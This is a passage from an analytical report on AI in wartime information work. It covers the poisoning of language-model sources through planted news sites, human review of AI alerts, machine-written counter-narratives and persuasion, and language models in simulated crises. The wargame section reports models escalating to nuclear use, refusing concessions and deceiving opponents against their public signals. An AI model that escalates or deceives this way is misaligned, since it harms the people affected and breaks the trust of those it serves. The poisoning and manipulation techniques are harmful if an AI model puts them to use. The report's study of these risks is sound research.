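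An assessment tool built on such a model would find a dozen apparently separate sites reporting the same retreat when it checked the rumour about the brigade, and might wrongly conclude that the story was well supported. The planted pages would make the tool miss more threats without any change to the tool itself.

The method resembles what Smith and colleagues call narrative laundering, which the KGB used in the 1980s. An operator places an invented story in one outlet, gets various others to repeat it, and waits for mainstream or foreign media to pick it up. By then few readers can tell where it started. Smith and colleagues write that generative AI and cheap publishing now allow networks of fake news sites to do this. Such networks could easily mislead a program that judges a claim by the number of sites carrying it.

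In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) audited three chatbots to see how often they got such subjects wrong. They asked each chatbot 28 questions about common Kremlin claims, including whether Ukraine had made up the massacre in Bucha, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They did this in October 2023 and again in May 2024, then compared the 504 answers with what reliable sources had established.

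In English, all three chatbots improved. Perplexity went from 61% accurate answers to 96%. By May 2024, Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, reached 75% and Microsoft's Copilot 64%. But Google's chatbot got worse in languages with less text available for training, which Makhortykh and colleagues say include Ukrainian and Russian. An office that relies on a commercial model should therefore repeat its tests in every language it uses whenever the company changes the model. These chatbots are now far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of current chatbots.

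Not every wrong answer in the audit repeated Russian disinformation. An answer that the war began in 2022 was marked inaccurate if it didn't mention 2014, though many people would say the same. A correct answer could also mislead. The United States does support biological laboratories in Ukraine, so "yes" was the correct answer to a question about them, but it could seem to confirm the Kremlin's claim that the laboratories develop weapons.

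How much planted material contributes to such errors is disputed. One explanation is that models repeat false claims because they have absorbed so many copies of them from planted articles. Another is that models go wrong mainly where reliable material is scarce, and would do so even without a deliberate campaign. Makhortykh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers, which can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to trace each wrong answer to the pages the chatbot had used, or compare models trained with and without the planted articles.

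The two explanations both apply in the case that matters most to a wartime office. Journalists and investigators have written a great deal about Bucha, so a search would find plenty of good evidence alongside a few thousand false articles. On the evening of the rumour, nobody has written anything reliable about the brigade, and a handful of planted pages could be all that a search finds. An office could protect its tool by limiting it to sources that staff have checked. This would exclude most planted sites, but it would also exclude an unknown local channel that was first to report a real retreat.

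## How human oversight changes the reliability of threat assessment

People who review a machine's alerts can raise precision by discarding false ones, but they can also lower recall by discarding real threats by mistake. They cannot catch a threat the machine never flagged, because they never see it.

The system in the earlier example screens 100,000 items a day, catches 450 of the 500 hostile ones and produces 4,975 false alerts. Suppose careful reviewers keep 90% of the true alerts and reject 80% of the false ones, while deferential reviewers keep 98% of the true ones but reject only 30% of the false ones. These rates are invented because nobody seems to have measured them for people who track hostile information.

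| | True alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 450 | 4,975 | 8% | 90% |
| Careful review | 405 | 995 | 29% | 81% |
| Deferential review | 441 | about 3,480 | 11% | 88% |

If reviewers keep a share k of the true alerts and reject a share r of the false ones, then:

ratio of true to false alerts after review = ratio before review × k / (1 − r)

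recall after review = recall before review × k

The ratio of true to false alerts starts at about 1 to 11. Careful review multiplies this ratio by 4.5, while deferential review multiplies it by only 1.4. A tired reviewer who approves half of the alerts at random leaves the ratio unchanged, so precision stays at 8% while recall falls from 90% to 45%. Even perfect reviewers can't raise recall above the machine's 90%, because they can only approve threats the machine has flagged.

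Whether careful review is better than deferential review depends on what an alert leads to. Careful review removes about 2,490 more false alerts but loses 36 more real threats, or one threat for every 69 false alerts. If an alert leads only to a quick second look, missing a threat may well be worse than 69 wasted looks. But if it leads officials to ask a platform to block a channel, wrongly blocking 69 channels is a lot of harm to accept to catch one more threat.

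Reviewing all 5,425 alerts a day at two minutes each would take about 181 hours, which would occupy 23 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

### Deference and distrust

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions from the machine, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving a false alert about a soldier's wife, and an analyst makes the second by ignoring the rumour about the brigade because nothing has flagged it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both errors occur in aviation and monitoring work with older automated systems, and the strength of the bias appears to vary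 with the task, the interface and accountability.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. A reviewer who rejects eleven out of twelve alerts from the system in the example isn't showing aversion, because about that many are false. Rejecting the same share would probably be aversion if the system had 80% precision.

A machine's past accuracy probably affects how carefully people check its output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A very good tool may therefore get the least scrutiny when it fails. A poor tool probably creates the opposite danger, because someone who has just rejected twenty alerts will find it easy to reject the next one,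 even if it is correct.

Reviewers may also ignore the machine altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of battlefield decisions that suggest people sometimes give no weight to a decision-support tool's data. An office that pays for both a tool and a reviewer then gets only the reviewer's unaided opinion.

### Experiments on military decisions

The best experiments on oversight in war concern identifying aircraft and approving strikes. None involved assessing a hostile message, so they are indirect evidence about information analysis.

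In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in training.

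Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to rely on it too much.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because switching answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five answers right in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The experiment mainly measured how willing they were to follow it. Its one result on accuracy covers people who had done badly in practice. Among them, those with little AI background moved to the right answer about half the time when they switched on an algorithm's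 advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured errors as well as switching, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

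Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. The figure may be too high. They counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers, and their 1,592 trials for the public are about as many as one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If they did, participants who were right from the start, and whose answers the AI confirmed, were counted as having rejected correct advice. The researchers do caution that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the machine.

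The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in real service, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, which matter a lot to an office that relies on alerts.

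*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap was widest where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky calls this "a single study with clear limitations".

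By these accounts, the Israeli experiments measured willingness to approve a strike, not whether approval was correct. Being less willing to approve a strike based on the machine's information is a mistake only if that information was as reliable as the officers'. Likewise, an explanation that raises approval improves decisions only if the recommendations should have been approved. Participants could also have trusted both the machine and the officers too much, even if they trusted the machine less.

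High stakes may account for some of the reluctance, as Shereshevsky suggests. A reviewer clearing two hundred alerts about Telegram posts would presumably be less reluctant than an officer approving an air strike. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how the British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system didn't use AI, but the case shows that people can defer to a machine for a long time without the pressure of combat.

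### When a reviewer makes a good machine worse

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people, an AI system and the two together on the same task. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

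The results depended heavily on whether people or the machine performed better alone. The combination did better than people alone where people outperformed the machine (g = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone where the machine outperformed people (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer of alerts does.

In one experiment covered by Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

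Spotting fake reviews is closer to information analysis than identifying aircraft or birds is, because it involves judging whether a text is genuine. If the comparison holds, an analyst who sees only the text of a post could make a good classifier's verdicts slightly worse. The analyst is in a much better position to judge the post if they can call the brigade to check it.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The same researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks, so the findings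 warrant more caution than the size of the update suggests. Its measures of performance include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

Results varied widely across the experiments in each review, so neither average can predict what would happen in a particular office. An office may want a person to approve an assessment even when the machine alone is more accurate, because someone has to answer for the decision.

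### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air-defence systems. Both track and identify aircraft and missiles, and can fire without human input while a person watches and can intervene. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita show that the two services used them very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics later faulted the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of developing judgement. The system had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and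 human oversight didn't prevent the error because a person confirmed an attack on a target the system had misidentified.

The Navy gave more weight to its crews' judgement. Several trained sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

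Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the machine's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which sounds more like a misreading under stress than distrust. Greater trust in the machine would help a crew that disbelieves its display, but a crew that misreads it needs a clearer display or more time.

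Automation bias doesn't fully explain the Patriot incidents either. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software that didn't suit the mission. Both systems also have long records of successful use, so these cases can't show which service's approach is safer.

On the night of the rumour, an information office could wrongly accept the tool's output or wrongly reject it. An officer under orders to answer quickly might approve an alert without checking it. Another, who has expected a Russian offensive all week, might dismiss the tool's low score for an ordinary post and treat the post as a sign that the offensive has begun.

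### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

To limit the machine's influence, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see its output. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites research, including work on data labelling, in which seeing an AI's output changed what people produced. Designers also use "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) says these are meant to reduce overreliance, but does not measure how well they work.

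The aircraft experiments included this remedy, because every participant answered before receiving advice. That may partly explain why participants followed wrong advice fairly rarely. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much difference the order made.

Hiding the machine's score isn't enough to make reviewers' judgement independent, because they know the machine has flagged everything in the alert queue. An office could mix in some unflagged items, so that a post's presence in the queue no longer reveals the machine's verdict. Independent judgement also takes longer than confirming a label. If it took four minutes an alert instead of two, total daily review time would rise from 181 hours to about 362. Independent review probably makes sense only for alerts that could lead to a public denial or a request to block a channel.

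### Checking what the machine didn't flag

Reviewers can correct a machine's failure to flag a threat only if they look beyond the items it flagged. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a similar problem in military targeting, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes one in public services. We found no test of sampling unflagged items in wartime information work, so we have to rely on arithmetic instead of evidence.

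In the example, the machine leaves 94,575 items unflagged, of which 50 are hostile, or about one in 1,900. A random sample of 1,000 a day would take 33 hours to read and would contain a hostile item only about every other day, so it would recover very few threats. Over a month, though, the samples would contain about 16 hostile items, and if reviewers recognised them, the office could roughly estimate how many threats the machine was missing.

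Analysts can find missed threats faster by checking the items where misses are likely. Suppose half of the missed threats are among 2,000 items that scored just below the threshold for an alert. A daily sample of 200 of those would take less than seven hours to review and contain two or three threats on average. It wouldn't catch a new hoax that the machine scored as obviously harmless, so some random sampling would still be necessary. Reports from local journalists or a brigade's press officer could also reveal threats that the machine missed, since they may hear a rumour without using the machine.

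### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's output helps the people using it. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on performance. In their 2026 update, they found that people working with AI made larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. That analysis was exploratory, and other features of those experiments could account for the difference. The Israeli experiments show that more information can make people more willing to accept a machine's recommendation, which helps only when the recommendation is good.

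The type of explanation a system gives probably affects how well people can review its output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that the most effective designs encourage people to verify an output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. For example, if a system flags a map posted online as hostile, a reviewer can check a list of the forty accounts that posted it and the minute at which each did so. A fluent paragraph about why the map looks hostile gives the reviewer much less to check, and a language model can write an equally fluent one for a false alert.

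### Training

The cadets' results suggest that training may help people resist wrong advice, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The cadets also got 77% of answers right in the practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%, though they were still better at resisting wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for this. They were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

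A short introduction to AI might make people rely on it too much, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little background in AI rely on it most. But they compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it focused more on procedures than on judging when the system might be wrong.

Training also has to keep up with the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing introduced new flight-control software on the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. Two crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An office that uses a commercial language model faces a milder version of this problem whenever the supplier changes the model, because reviewers may have learned to watch for errors that the new version no longer makes.

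An office could slip old cases with known answers into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. Reviewers would learn which errors they tend to miss. The office could also use the results to estimate its own k and r, and so tell whether reviewers were improving the machine's assessments or making them worse.

### Limiting the workload

Reviewers with too many alerts either hurry or leave some unread. Fortune (2024) reported claims by unnamed intelligence officers that Israeli reviewers spent only seconds checking each target proposed by the Lavender system, because the list was so long. Fortune couldn't verify the claims, and the Israeli military said it directed strikes only at military targets and operatives. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports of hasty checks were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to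 accept.

Understaffing alone could lead an information office to rush its checks. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts have 60 hours between them, or about 40 seconds for each of the 5,425 alerts. If they spend two minutes on each, they can read only 1,800, about a third. Unless the machine ranks the alerts well, those will include about 149 of the 450 true ones, and careful reviewers will keep 134. Recall falls to 27%, mainly because most of the true alerts go unread.

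A stricter threshold could work better. Suppose it cuts the machine's recall from 90% to 80% but reduces the share of harmless items it wrongly flags from 5% to 1%. The machine produces 400 true alerts and 995 false ones, which ten people can review in about 47 of their 60 hours. At the careful rates, they pass on 360 true alerts and 199 false ones, for a precision of 64% and a recall of 72%. The reviewers pass on more than twice as many real threats as before, even though the machine catches fewer. Whether a real tool would improve this much depends on how clearly it separates hostile posts from harmless ones.

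Limited capacity can also restrain a state. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with Yuval Shany, argues that armed forces have never attacked every lawful target, partly because they couldn't. His example is software that proposes fifty targets a day where people might have found a hundred in a year. His argument is theoretical and concerns air strikes, but an office that could review 5,000 alerts a day might act against far more channels than before, with a defensible reason in each case. Reviewers who judge alerts one at a time are unlikely to notice the total, so someone else would have to track it and decide how much blocking is too much.

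## Whether machines can write counter-narratives and choose a strategy

Once reviewers have confirmed that the rumour about the brigade is hostile and false, somebody must decide whether to answer it, whom to address and what the answer should achieve, and somebody must write the answer. People who argue about AI in this work often treat choosing a strategy and writing the text as one ability. There is good evidence that language models can write persuasively, but much less on whether they can choose a strategy well, and most of that comes from simulated wars.

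### A system that writes answers to pro-Russian narratives

Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, describe a system that writes counter-narratives. They first reduced about 10,000 English-language posts from X to three common pro-Russian claims. The language model Llama 3.1 then answered each claim in every combination of 13 rhetorical techniques and 10 writing styles, producing 390 texts. Five political science undergraduates compared the texts in pairs and picked the one they found more convincing, more emotionally stirring or more likely to be shared.

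Repetition in an emotional style convinced them most. Fear-mongering in an empathic style stirred the strongest emotions, and card stacking (presenting only the evidence for one side) did best for sharing when combined with metaphor. These techniques closely resemble those that Texty's experts marked as manipulation in Telegram posts, so a tool trained on those posts would probably flag the state's own counter-narratives. Kronfeld and colleagues write that their framework excludes deceptive or coercive tactics, which is hard to reconcile with card stacking.

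In the second stage, the system wrote answers to 20 narratives and improved them through repeated criticism. Each narrative had three writing agents, one for each of the students' criteria. Another 18 agents impersonated real pro-Russian users of X, working from summaries and samples of their posts. They scored every draft and listed its good and bad points. One agent condensed their comments, and another used the condensed version to rewrite the writing agent's instructions. This process repeated for up to 25 rounds.

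Kronfeld and colleagues then asked the two most consistent students whether they agreed with the simulated users. At first the students agreed only on persuasiveness, and only when the scores were far apart. Many of the texts had bad grammar, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis, which apparently didn't bother the simulated users. After the researchers added instructions about natural writing, the students preferred the refined texts to unrefined ones in 81% to 84% of comparisons. The unrefined texts seem to have been written without those instructions, so the students may have preferred the refined texts as much for their grammar as for their persuasiveness.

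The comparison with human experts covers only harmful language. Automatic classifiers rated the machine's refined texts about as civil as the experts', with an average toxicity of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.076 and 0.062 for two collections written by trained staff of non-governmental organisations. Nobody compared how persuasive the texts were or checked the machine's facts.

Finally, the simulated users rated how persuasive the narratives were with and without an answer. The narratives scored 91 out of 100 on their own, 57 alongside an ordinary model's answer and 50 alongside a refined one, so most of the drop came from having any answer at all. The drop is also suspiciously large for committed supporters of Russia who had read a single reply, and the prompt had told the agents to consider the additional arguments. Kronfeld and colleagues checked that the agents reproduced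 the style of the accounts they impersonated, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the agents respond to arguments as those users would.

### Persuasion measured on people

Much better evidence comes from experiments with human audiences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person of a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average version of the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

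A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. These results imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. That figure is more relevant to a ministry, which mostly publishes statements and can't chat with every resident of a town.

The researchers also varied the persuasion strategy. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

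*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second series of experiments, which compared newer models with people. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Hours of coaching with the same AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

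The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to depend mainly on supplying more information, which helps in a long chat but much less in a short correction on local radio.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The fading hardly matters for a rumour about tonight's front line, but a state answering a years-long narrative that the EU is prolonging the war would have to keep repeating its case.

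All these participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and in the first 2026 experiment they discussed British policy with their persuader for a median of 14 minutes. People deciding whether to flee a town would have less patience and more at stake. The experiments show that machines can write persuasively for willing readers, but not that a ministry's post would reach frightened people and calm them.

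### Why inaccuracy costs a state more than a debater

Several methods that made the models more persuasive in 2025 also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

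Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation for the combined settings, compared with about 0.9 for the study averages.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Perhaps models run out of accurate claims when asked for many. Further training on successful conversations made the open models more accurate and barely changed their persuasiveness, so an office might avoid much of the inaccuracy by choosing its model carefully and asking for fewer claims.

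A debater could be quite inaccurate without being caught or becoming less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. The debater's audience also has no reason to check the claims afterwards.

A ministry has to address the same town again tomorrow. By then, people there will know whether the brigade held its position, and if this denial was false, they will discount the next one. Russian outlets will also search the statement for errors, and one mistake about the brigade's location could discredit everything true in it.

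If a press officer needs three minutes to verify each claim, a text with six claims takes 18 minutes to check and one with 22 takes more than an hour. The claim-heavy style that does best in these experiments is therefore poorly suited to an urgent correction. One verified statement from the brigade's commander, with the time he made it, would probably serve the town better than twenty arguments, though none of these experiments tested that. Kronfeld and colleagues did not include accuracy among the goals their system optimised, and they suggest adding a step that checks claims against retrieved sources.

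### What a choice of strategy requires

A strategy needs an aim. The office might want to keep the road clear tonight, or to convince foreign allies that the front is holding. The first aim requires a messenger local people trust and a message they can act on, while the second may require a map in English and can wait until morning. A model asked only to "counter the rumour" has to guess which aim to pursue.

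The office also needs some idea of who has seen the rumour, whom they believe and what they might do. It has to consider the enemy's next move too. If the ministry denies that the brigade has fled, the hostile channel may demand film of the trenches as proof. The enemy may even have spread the rumour to obtain that film.

The most difficult estimate is whether an answer would spread the claim. Suppose R people have already seen the rumour and will see the answer, which reduces the share of them who flee by d. Another N people first hear of the rumour from the answer, and a share f of them flee because of it. The answer keeps more people off the road than it sends onto it if:

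R × d > N × f

In an invented example, 3,000 people have seen the rumour, and 1,500 of them are among the local radio station's 40,000 listeners. If a broadcast denial cuts the share of those 1,500 who flee by 20 percentage points, it keeps 300 people at home. But if 1% of the other 38,500 listeners decide to leave as a precaution, it causes 385 people to leave. A denial with the same wording, posted in the town's own chat group, might reach the same 1,500 people and only 2,000 others, in which case it would keep 300 at home and cause 20 to leave.

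The calculation changes if many of those listeners would have heard the rumour later anyway. The broadcast then warns them and may make them less likely to flee. A language model can set all this out in seconds and suggest the chat group. It can't look up d or f, which an office would have to measure, and an experienced press officer is also guessing at them.

### Language models in simulated crises

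Researchers have tested strategic judgement mainly by having models run countries in simulated crises. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models each ran a simulation in which eight invented nations chose from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the timing. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and human experts played out a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

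The models of 2024 are long out of date, and a later experiment suggests users can easily change this behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 14-day simulation with a small model from Mistral. The average escalation score fell by 48% when they lowered the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) from 1 to 0.01, and by 57% when they asked the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting.

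Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation isn't a fixed property of a model, since the model they tested showed more restraint when told to think about it. But restraint can be the wrong choice, and they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. They also tested only one model.

More recent models escalated too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

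The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence.

GPT-5.2 played very differently under deadlines. It lost every open-ended game but won 75% of those with a time limit, and its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's caution as weakening resolve, then lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

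*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students in four training exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Students and models received the same briefings and options. The models chose the same option as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

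A model that disagrees with students isn't necessarily wrong. The models' explanations may be more informative, because all six emphasised stability and cooperation and said little about what an adversary might do. Payne's models reasoned at length about deceiving their opponents. This is most likely because Payne's simulation required them to predict an opponent who was also making moves, whereas the training exercises required only a choice and a justification. How well a model appears to reason about strategy evidently depends a lot on how the question is framed.

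*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, measured how consistent a model's advice is. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. On prompts about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (GLM, another Chinese model) of their answers. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

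All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a temperature of 1, so some variation was to be expected. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the results can't show which models gave good advice.

### What the simulations imply for communication

These simulations are weak evidence of how a model would handle a rumour. They involve armies and governments rather than frightened residents, and threatening nuclear force is very different from issuing a press release. A model that escalates in a quarter of its games would not necessarily recommend an aggressive denial a quarter of the time.

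The inconsistency seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns how models answer difficult questions in general. A duty officer who asks only once sees one confident recommendation and can't tell whether the model would repeat it. Asking five times, with the options in a different order each time, takes little effort. Five different answers would be a good reason to distrust all of them, although agreement among them wouldn't rule out a mistake.

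An adviser on communication must sometimes recommend silence, or an admission that the line has moved. Models that never concede anything in a war game, like those in Payne's results, might be reluctant to recommend either. An office could test this by giving them old cases in which silence turned out well. Some of the cases should have a deadline, because real ones nearly always do.

The models' use of public signals is also a concern. When stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would. This may be a good tactic in a game that ends after a few dozen turns, but a ministry that needs people to believe it for years can't rely on an adviser that would sacrifice its credibility for an advantage.

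### Whether counter-messages change anything

Even a well-worded answer to the right audience might have no effect. Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures* and concluded that fact-checking can reduce the harm done by false information, but that much less was known about the other measures that governments, platforms and civil society use.

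Three years later, Bateman and Jackson's guide for the Carnegie Endowment, *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), reported that researchers still understood even the most-studied interventions poorly and that progress would take decades. It adds that leaders often don't realise how little is known. Practitioners do have some research to draw on. *Best Practices for Countering Malign Influence* (2025), a guide from the American research organisation CNA, uses a literature review to advise on matters such as when to intervene.

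Part of the difficulty is that a message's effects are hard to measure. Surveys before and after a message can show that it changed people's beliefs, if a comparable group didn't see it, but people who change their beliefs may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, which is why they also tested donations. They could measure donations exactly because they controlled who spoke to whom and how much each person could give. A ministry controls neither, and its readers may hear other accounts of the same rumour within the hour.

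Ukraine's campaigns are easier to describe than to evaluate. *Building the Consensus Narrative* (Miller, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, analyses official Ukrainian posts in English on X, mainly from the first year of the full-scale war. It identifies the main messages, the emotions and identities they appealed to, and the groups they addressed. It argues that such operations could shape consensus on major international issues, but lists quantifying their impact among its assumptions and limitations. Western audiences were also watching the invasion itself, so a rise in support for Ukraine after a series of posts wouldn't show that the posts had caused it.

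Claims that counter-narratives worked often fail to separate their effect from other causes. Vlahčević Lisinski, in *It’s not just missiles that are hitting Kyiv*, writes that credible counter-narratives did more than any platform rule to defeat the propaganda of Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, in the election of April 2026. Fidesz had campaigned on fatigue with Ukraine, using AI-generated images and fake endorsements, and it lost heavily. But it had governed for 16 years, and voters may have had many other reasons to want a change. The article gives no measurement that separates these reasons from the effect of counter-narratives.

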